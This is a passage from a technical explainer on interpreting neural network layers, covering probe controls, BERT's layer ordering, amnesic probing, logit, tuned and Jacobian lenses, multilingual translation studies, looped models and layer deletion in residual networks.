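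The control also changed which layer seemed to represent parts of speech better, which matters more for a staged reading. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word's identity to narrow down its part of speech a great deal. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy even on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors.

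Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective probe. The control score depends on how easily a probe can identify words, which is partly a property of the representation, so it doesn't measure the probe alone. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorizes thousands of words needs a long description even if it is accurate.

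A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe could use in a given task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can still use this shortcut, and the real probe can beat it only by using other information. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probe beat the control probe by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average margin was 0.263.

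### The BERT ranking

BERT learns by filling in hidden words in a sentence, and it can attend to the words on both sides of each gap. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick froze BERT's weights and trained probes for eight tasks. Each probe receives one or two stretches of text, called spans, and predicts a label. The examples below show each kind of label, mostly using the invented sentence "Maria sold her car".

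| Task | What a correct label would state |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | "sold" is a verb |
| Constituents | "her car" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "Maria" is the subject of "sold" |
| Named entities | "Maria" is a person |
| Semantic roles | "her car" is the thing sold |
| Coreference | "her" refers to Maria |
| Semantic proto-roles | Maria was aware of taking part in the event |
| Relations | in "the engine of the car", the engine is part of the car |

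For each task they trained one probe on the word embeddings alone, another on the embeddings and layer 1, another that also received layer 2, and so on to the top. Each probe reads a weighted mix of the layers available to it and learns the weights during training. The gain of layer $\ell$ is the improvement that comes with adding it,

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}^{(\ell)} - \text{Score}^{(\ell-1)},$$

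and the expected layer is the average depth, weighted by these gains:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose the score is 0.60 with embeddings alone, then 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90 as the probe gets layers 1, 2 and 3. The gains are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.20 + 2 \times 0.10 + 3 \times 0}{0.30} \approx 1.33.$$

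The calculation leaves out the starting score of 0.60, which is two thirds of the final score. An expected layer describes only where the improvement over the embeddings comes from, and that improvement may be a small part of what the probe can read.

Part-of-speech tagging had the lowest expected layer in BERT, followed by constituents, named entities, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline, and that the regions responsible for them appear in the pipeline's order.

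Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes consistently labeled "toronto" as the target of the action from layer 2 or 3 onward. Its entity label changed from a place to an organization, the team, only somewhere between layers 3 and 7, so the semantic role came before the entity type, the reverse of the average order. Another sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a proper name. Its part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity label changed from a date to an organization in layers 4 and 5. Between layers 6 and 9, the probes began to label it as the one doing the blacking out.

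Tenney and colleagues took such cases to mean that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions. That may be right, but the probe at each depth is a separate classifier. As with the frames of the AlphaFold film, a change in label from one probe to the next doesn't show that the model ever represented the first label or used it.

### How span length can reverse the order

A task can have a high expected layer because it requires semantic knowledge or because its examples involve words that are far apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, separated these explanations by measuring context length, the distance between the first and last token that a prediction concerns. For several tasks, including dependencies and coreference, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

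This can reverse a ranking, as in an invented case where task A has an expected layer of 2 on short spans and 6 on long ones. Task B has 3 and 7, so it comes one layer later than A at either length. If the examples for A are mostly long, those for B are mostly short, and the probes' total gain is the same at both lengths, A can come later than B overall.

| Task | Short spans | Long spans | Examples | Expected layer overall |
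|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 90% long | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 90% short | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4 |

Task A now appears 2.2 layers later than B. Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.

Slobodkin and colleagues found a real pair of tasks that can behave this way in the 12-layer version of BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of context lengths. But when they compared dependencies with a context length of at least 9 to entities with a length of 3 to 5, dependencies came out later. They describe this as an extreme case, but context length also affected more ordinary comparisons. Giving two tasks the same distribution of lengths changed the difference between their expected layers by as much as 1.24 layers.

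If each task may have any mixture of context lengths, the seven tasks that Slobodkin and colleagues tested can appear in 196 different orders. In one of these, named entities come after semantic roles and relations. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so context length can't produce every ranking, and some pairs must keep their order under every mixture. The tasks may still differ in depth, but the results undermine the inference from a task's overall average depth to the kind of linguistic knowledge that BERT processes there. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend comparing tasks at equal context lengths or giving them the same distribution of lengths.

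### What an average layer hides

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, objected to using the expected layer as a measure. They noticed that the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight of Tenney's tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The tasks with a late expected layer had gains spread over more layers, not concentrated in the late ones. A task that gained equally from each of BERT's 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though the middle layers contributed no more than the others.

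The results fit this explanation nearly as well as they fit a pipeline. Across the eight tasks, the pipeline order had a correlation of 0.933 with expected layer and −0.869 with a measure of how unevenly the gains were distributed. Niu and colleagues point out that BERT would produce the same data if it carried surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel through all its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. Tenney and colleagues had also computed a second average, which weights each layer by its share of the full probe's mix. Its correlation with the pipeline order was only 0.319, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight tasks.

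Another difficulty is that scores sometimes fell when a probe received an extra layer, even though the probe could in principle have ignored it. Late drops have a large effect on the average. In the earlier example, changing the last score from 0.90 to 0.85 makes the final gain −0.05 and lowers the expected layer from 1.33 to 1.00, although layers 1 and 2 have not changed.

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc to avoid relying on accuracy. In each layer, GridLoc learns to form a weighted mix of the vectors for the words in a sentence. It then forms a weighted mix of the layers and predicts the label from the result. Unlike the mixing weights in Tenney's probes, these weights can differ from one sentence to the next. Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on the 12-layer BERT with ten tasks, from sentence length to verb tense, using 20 random seeds and recording 30 rounds of training for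 each. They measured how well the layer with the most weight followed the order surface, syntax, semantics, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. It was 0.503 for all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the two surface tasks.

The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence, and the amount of variation depended on the random seed. For detecting swapped neighboring words, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. The words that received the most weight were much more stable. On the tense task, for example, the probe gave the most weight to the verb in almost every layer.

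GridLoc relies on attention weights, and researchers disagree about whether these show what matters to a classifier. The "semantic" group also included tense and the grammatical number of the subject, and Niu and colleagues accept a reviewer's point that these are arguably matters of grammar. The low figure of 0.134 may therefore reflect the grouping of the tasks as much as it reflects BERT. The evidence for separating surface properties from the rest is stronger.

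*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found roughly the same order in Dutch as Tenney and colleagues, both in BERTje, a model trained only on Dutch, and in a multilingual BERT. For 85% of the words in a test set, probes on every layer of both models gave the right part of speech. The remaining 1,720 words, which at least one probe got wrong, became readable at different depths, so a single depth for "part of speech" averages over several patterns. Nouns were readable early, while accuracy on verbs continued to improve for more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the later layers. Accuracy on tags with a fixed membership, such as determiners and pronouns, improved over about six layers and then stayed level.

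### Newer decoder models

Most current language models are decoders, which, unlike BERT, attend only to the text so far. For decoders, the evidence for a coarse ordering, with surface properties readable in earlier layers than abstract ones, is stronger than the evidence for the full sequence of tasks found in BERT. One reason is that few models have been probed widely. *Holmes* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic competence, reviewed over 270 probing studies and found that only three language models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks.

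*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.1 could identify a text's language and tense well in early layers, while scores for its subject and for whether a statement is true peaked in the middle layers. The finer division between syntax and semantics is less certain. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntax comes before semantics, and calls its own geometric results a partial confirmation.

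Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages. They probed for a word's dictionary form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked", and for its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes recovered the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but their accuracy then fell steadily, most steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Accuracy fell less for probes with a hidden layer, so some of the information remains in a form that linear probes can't recover. Accuracy for inflection stayed at 90% or more at every depth in most languages.

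Inflection therefore has no stage of its own in these models, although a classical pipeline would handle it near the start. The fading of word identity could also explain the coarse ordering. A probe can easily decode word identity from an early layer, the same advantage that Hewitt and Liang suspected in ELMo. Any task that depends mostly on word identity will then peak early, whether or not the early layers compute anything for it.

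### Removing what the probe found

All these rankings measure what probes can decode from a layer, not what the network uses. For instance, probes and interventions disagree in Darade and Thorat's arithmetic networks. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the results of syntax probes don't explain how well models do on targeted syntax tests. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use more directly by deleting a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

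Their method begins with an ordinary linear probe. Its weights pick out certain directions in the space of activations, and the method removes those directions from every state. For a single direction, given by a vector $w$ of length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

which leaves the probe nothing to read, because $w \cdot h' = 0$. Other directions may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its directions as well, and repeated this until the best linear probe scored within a point of always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters. As *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues, ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information.

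Removing hundreds of directions would damage almost any computation, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They first tried both removals on the final state of the 12-layer BERT, which has 768 dimensions. With the words visible in the input, BERT reproduced 94% of them before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
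|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing them hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries did not matter, since word prediction improved slightly without them, even though probes could read them with over 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. We can conclude little from the result for dependency labels, because removing 738 of 768 directions left almost nothing of the state, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

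Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to the effect of removing the property (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, especially since the method removed very different numbers of directions for each. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because it shows directly that a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't need at that point. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, the effect was largest around layers 5 to 7.

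The same layer-by-layer test partly contradicts the pipeline. With the words visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than with random removal, although Tenney and colleagues had placed this property earliest. Probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. With the words hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

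These figures don't provide a corrected order either. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points, so BERT had largely restored the information. The method removes only what linear probes can read, and later layers can apparently rebuild the property from what remains. Removal at layer 11 leaves only one layer to rebuild it, which may partly explain why it does so much more harm.

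## Reading a prediction from the middle layers

A language model's final readout turns the last layer's state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can also apply this readout to the state after an earlier layer and see which tokens get the highest probabilities. Methods that do this are called lenses, and unlike probes for syntax or meaning, they need no labeled examples. The results often look like a rough prediction that improves layer by layer, but a lens trained to match the final answer will show steady improvement even in a network that never forms an early prediction.

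### The logit lens

The simplest lens comes from a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2 by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. The version of GPT-2 in most of the examples has 48 layers, a state of 1,600 numbers at each position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

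where Norm is the model's final normalization and $W_U$ its output matrix. The scores that go into the softmax are called logits, hence the name. The calculation is what the model would do if all the remaining layers wrote zero.

The post shows the results in a table with a column for each position in a text and a row for each layer, with the top token in each cell. One text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was at one point "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" and then a comma, though the text continues with "billion". A typical column begins with nonsense, moves on to words of roughly the right kind, and then approaches the final answer.

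In some columns, the correct word reaches the top only in the very last layers. This happened with the second "plasma" in a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", even though the information was available at an earlier position all along. nostalgebraist also points out that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its state at every layer, which would make the lens output meaningless. Nonsensical lens output from an early layer therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks information about the next token.

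### The tuned lens

To compare a lens's output $q$ with the model's final output $p$, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

summed over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the lens gives a low probability to tokens that the model favors. If the model is certain of "red" and the lens gives "red" a probability of 0.25, the divergence is 2 bits.

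Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, used this measure to show how badly the logit lens can fail. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text and compared the lens's averages with the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had read.

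Part of the trouble is that later layers write something other than zero on average, and the logit lens leaves this out. The state's format also drifts with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

As with a probe, training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. It minimizes the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))$ over many texts. The target is the model's own output rather than the actual next word, so learning facts about language that are not reflected in that output doesn't reduce the loss. The tuned lens's predictions were much closer to the final output than the logit lens's, and far less biased.

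Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to list the top tokens in Llama 3 8B as it judged whether a text was positive or negative. These are some of the entries, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layers | Among the top two tokens |
|---|---|
| 6 | "neighborhood" |
| 7 to 14 | a line break |
| 15 | "289" |
| 17 | "love" |
| 18 | "neutral" |
| 19 to 23 | "positive" |
| 24 to 26 | "positive", with and without a leading space |
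| 27 and 28 | "positive", "neutral" |

This can look like a train of thought that moves from formatting to an emotional tone to a verdict, though it may not be one.

### Convergence without a guess

A calculation shows why that reading could be wrong. Suppose the state at some layer contains only certain information $z$ about the text. Of all possible lenses, the one with the lowest average KL divergence outputs

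$$q(v \mid z) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(v) \mid z\,],$$

which is the model's final prediction averaged over all texts that share $z$. A tuned lens can apply only a limited kind of map, but its training pushes it toward this average.

Suppose two texts are equally common. The model's final output is "red" with probability 0.6 and "the" with 0.4 for the first text, and "seven" with 0.6 and "the" with 0.4 for the second. If an early layer's state doesn't distinguish the texts, the best lens gives "the" 0.4, "red" 0.3 and "seven" 0.3, which diverges from either final output by 0.6 bits. If a later layer's state does distinguish them, the best lens reproduces each final output and the divergence drops to zero. For the first text, the top token therefore changes from "the" to "red". The earlier "the" came from the lens averaging over the two texts, not from a guess that the network later revised.

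Smooth convergence under a tuned lens, like the falling error of Alain and Bengio's probes, therefore can't distinguish iterative refinement from a staged procedure.

Belrose and colleagues tried to show by intervention that their lens relies on the same information as the model. They looked for the direction $v$ in the state that mattered most to the lens, measuring its influence by

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

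Here $f$ is the lens, and $r(h,v)$ is the state with its component along $v$ replaced by the average over the dataset. They then searched for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. When they ablated the same directions in the model, at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the effects on the lens, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

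They also tested whether the lens's prediction and the model's change in the same way. They replaced the values of the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then compared the resulting shifts in the two predictions. In Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These experiments resolve the concern that the lens uses information the model doesn't, which is a real problem for ordinary probes. They don't show that the information is a guess. In the example with "red" and "seven", a feature that merely distinguishes the two texts would pass both tests, because changing it would move the lens and the model toward the same word. Testing whether the information is a guess would require changing the supposed guess itself.

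Belrose and colleagues also report more direct evidence for refinement. A lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with little loss, as one would expect if the layers were updating a prediction in a common format. However, residual addition could also help explain this, because it carries most of the state unchanged from one layer to the next. A lens also transfers less well to distant layers.

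The other result concerns the direction of each write. If $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the error of the prediction read directly from state $h$, a small write $g$ changes it by about

$$\left\langle g, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \right\rangle,$$

which is negative when the write improves the prediction. In Pythia 6.9B it was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The alignment was much stronger than chance but weak in absolute terms, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in size. That corresponds to at most 0.25% of the write's squared length. Layers do tend to improve the immediate prediction, then, but this leaves plenty of room for other work. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* also found that the error decreases along the residual stream, and that the speed of convergence reflects how uncertain the model is.

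### When the tuned lens skips a step

Researchers at Anthropic found cases where the tuned lens hides an intermediate result. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared it with a lens whose matrix does not come from matching the output. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final state at the same or a later position $t'$, and averages the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

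$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The top tokens are the words that a state tends to make the model produce, now or later. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get from Mars to the answer "red", this lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave fragments of words until 58% of the way through the model, and then "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues think the early state reveals what kind of token is coming, and that the tuned lens then outputs the likeliest token of that kind, as the averaging argument predicts.

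They chose that prompt to illustrate the problem, but they also compared the three lenses systematically on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on every set, and the tuned lens did worst overall. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, so a lens can predict the answer better while revealing less about how the model reaches it.

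They then intervened on the directions that each lens associates with an intermediate word. Swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept more often than the same swap with the other lenses. Unlike a list of tokens, this result is evidence that the model uses those directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the Jacobian lens works mainly with single tokens and is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

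### Guess-then-refine

Gupta and colleagues make the most detailed case that language models guess and then refine. They gave four models the openings of Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to find the top token at each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was not among the thousand most common, it almost always changed.

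They explain that an early layer has little context, so common words are the best guess. That is true, but it also applies to the lens. A lens that learns to match the final output from an uninformative state will rank common words highest whether or not the model itself predicts them at that layer.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for bias in the tuned lens. In the first, the average probability the lens gave each token matched the average in the model's final output, so the lens doesn't inflate common words overall. This doesn't rule out averaging, though, because a lens that averages final predictions would also match them on average. In the second, they trained a lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less than normal, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is better evidence that early states themselves favor common words, although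 it concerns a single token. The logit lens instead ranked rare tokens highest in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures at that depth, which is plausible, but the finding then depends on the tuned lens.

They also measured how early the model's final choice first becomes the top-ranked token. Determiners such as "the" did so around layer 5 on average in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Common words have a head start because they rank first by default and so sometimes match the final choice by chance. Measuring when a token reached the top for the last time gave a similar ordering, so the head start isn't the whole explanation. For facts whose answers had three tokens, the first token emerged around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around 20 and the third around 12. Each token of an answer makes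 the next easier to predict. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that later layers mostly make fine adjustments.

Gupta and colleagues propose that a model answers multiple-choice questions in two phases, gathering the permitted answers among its top tokens in the first half of its layers and selecting one of them in the rest. They tested this by activation patching, with a sentiment question as the donor and a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as the recipient. At each layer in turn, they copied the donor run's state at the position where the answer was due into the same layer of the recipient run.

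After a patch to an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D. After a patch to a layer beyond a transition in the middle of the model, it answered "positive" or "negative", which makes no sense as a reply to the question. The lens wasn't used in this experiment, but it predicted the location of the transition well in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B it placed the transition too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't a permitted answer, ranked among the top tokens.

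The switch shows that by the middle of the model, the state at the answer position determines which set of answers the model will use. At earlier depths, later layers can still get this information from the rest of the prompt through attention. Some switch was bound to occur, because a patch at the last layer copies the donor's answer, while at the start there is little to copy except the latest token. Where the switch happens and how well the lens predicts it are therefore more informative than the fact that it occurs.

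The experiment is weaker evidence for two phases. If the model first collects the options and later decides between them, patching just after the transition should transfer the pair "positive" and "negative" but not the donor's choice between them. Gupta and colleagues counted either word as a sentiment answer, so their measure can't distinguish a pair of options from a finished decision. The experiment also doesn't test whether the common words that the lens finds in early layers affect anything later.

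### Do multilingual models work in English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. When the model translates single words into Chinese, such as the French "fleur", it appears to go through English first. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability at the last position. Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same result. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

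They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to turn a middle state into the final Chinese word. The lens would therefore have hidden the English words they were looking for.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English tokens lie closest to those concepts because most of the training text was English. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. The logit lens labels every state with tokens, so a concept shared by all languages could come out as "flower". Most of the middle state lies in directions that have little to do with output tokens, which the logit lens doesn't show. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the state aligned with the output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. In the 80-layer version, this relative alignment was about 20% until layer 70 and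 then rose to 30% as the output changed from English to Chinese.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In one experiment, the donor prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate a word such as "book" from German to Italian, and the recipient prompt asked it to translate a different word, such as "lemon", from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last position from the donor prompt to the recipient prompt, one layer at a time.

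| Patched layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The Italian word for "lemon" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so later layers must have combined the donor's output language with the recipient's word. At this position, then, the language is present before the concept, and later computation uses the language. This is stronger evidence of a step than the sentiment experiment provides, because the output mixes information from the two runs. The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

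To test whether the concept itself is tied to a language, they replaced the state at the position of the word to be translated with an average over donor prompts that presented the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should not represent any of them clearly. Instead, the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than when the state came from a single donor. Several other models also improved, including Aya 23 8B, a model trained to be multilingual.

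This rules out the simple picture in which each language pair has its own concepts. It doesn't fully settle whether the shared form has anything specifically English about it, because the five states would also agree, and their average would also work, if the model converted every word to an English-like form. In a later example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce a Chinese answer, and both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens gave "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer. English labels are therefore not unique to Llama 2, but we can't tell from a label alone whether the state encodes an English word or the idea of size.

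### Hidden steps in models that loop

Some language models run the same few layers several times before they produce a token. Their designers hope the extra passes will let a model reason internally without writing out its steps, so these models are a natural place to look for intermediate results.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined Huginn-3.5B, which has two opening layers, four that repeat and two closing ones. With 16 passes through the repeating layers, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs the state through the two closing layers before the readout.

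The lenses gave contradictory results on arithmetic questions. For the state after the fourth repeating layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. For the state after the first, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one lens might have concluded that the model works on numbers in some layers and loses them in others.

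Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a likely explanation. In many of the looped models they studied, the state at each repeating layer settles to its own fixed point, so the state follows the same cycle on every pass. They also found that each pass tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model. Comparing one layer with itself across passes therefore makes more sense than comparing neighboring layers.

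Lu and colleagues did this for 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model computed the intermediate result first, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. Across the questions, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few passes, with the answer ahead, although the two changed places around the sixth pass in most examples. The comparison token was "the", which is a weak control because any digit might rise when the question is arithmetic. A digit with no role in the problem would have been a better control.

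More passes also helped little on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose from 3.11% with 4 passes to 4.93% with 32 and then leveled off, compared with at least 24.87% when the model wrote out its reasoning. This is good evidence that Huginn's loop doesn't replace written reasoning, but weaker evidence that no intermediate results exist. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such results might take a form that neither lens can decode.

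*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes a small network where that seems to be the case. The network has 30 million parameters and learned 2,000 artificial facts about 200 entities. Each question requires following a chain of 1 to 10 facts. None of the intermediate entities appeared in the readout at any pass or chain length. The correct answer reached the top later for longer chains. The median was pass 1 for a single fact and pass 4 for ten. The answer arrived abruptly, with the gap between the top two scores typically changing by 5.8 to 8.0 in a single pass, while 90% of other changes were smaller than 1.

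The dependence on chain length suggests that the network does some work in sequence that the lens doesn't show, and the sudden jump doesn't look like gradual refinement. But ten facts took far fewer than ten passes, so the network doesn't follow one link per pass. The two training runs that Lam-Muir compared started from the same random seed, so other runs might behave differently.

Larger looped models don't necessarily follow this pattern. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examined eight of them using only their direct outputs. In most, the predicted token was largely settled within the first one or two passes, while Huginn's prediction settled more gradually. Harder problems did not change how the predictions developed.

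## Deleting and reordering whole layers

Pictures, probes and lenses show what a network's states contain while it runs as usual. Researchers can test more directly whether later layers need earlier ones by deleting a layer, or running the layers in a different order, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Many networks still perform surprisingly well, which rules out the simplest staged reading, in which every layer needs the result of the one directly before it. But the size of the drop in performance is a poor guide to what a particular layer does.

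Veit and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first was a plain stacked network of the VGG type, with 15 layers. They gave every layer 128 channels so that they could remove any one and still connect the rest. Removing any single layer raised the error to about 90%, no better than guessing. The second was a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks. They deleted a block by setting to zero the output it adds to its input. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting a block where the image shrinks did more damage, but the damage was still modest.

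The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks. It was still around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone, but removing 20 did severe damage. They also swapped random pairs of blocks, which puts some later transformations before earlier ones, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. The network had no special training to tolerate these changes. A network they trained with stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training, was only slightly more resilient.

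### The eight paths through three blocks

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by the many short paths through a residual network. Written out in full, three residual blocks compute

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big).$$

With three blocks there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and deleting block 2 leaves four of them.

| Blocks on the path | All paths | Paths left without block 2 |
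|---|---|---|
| None | input passes straight through | input passes straight through |
| One | 1; 2; 3 | 1; 3 |
| Two | 1, 2; 1, 3; 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Three | 1, 2, 3 | none |

A plain network has only the path through all three blocks, so any deletion breaks it.

Long paths suffer most because they are more likely to contain the deleted block. If $d$ of $n$ blocks go, the share of paths of length $x$ that remain is

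$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

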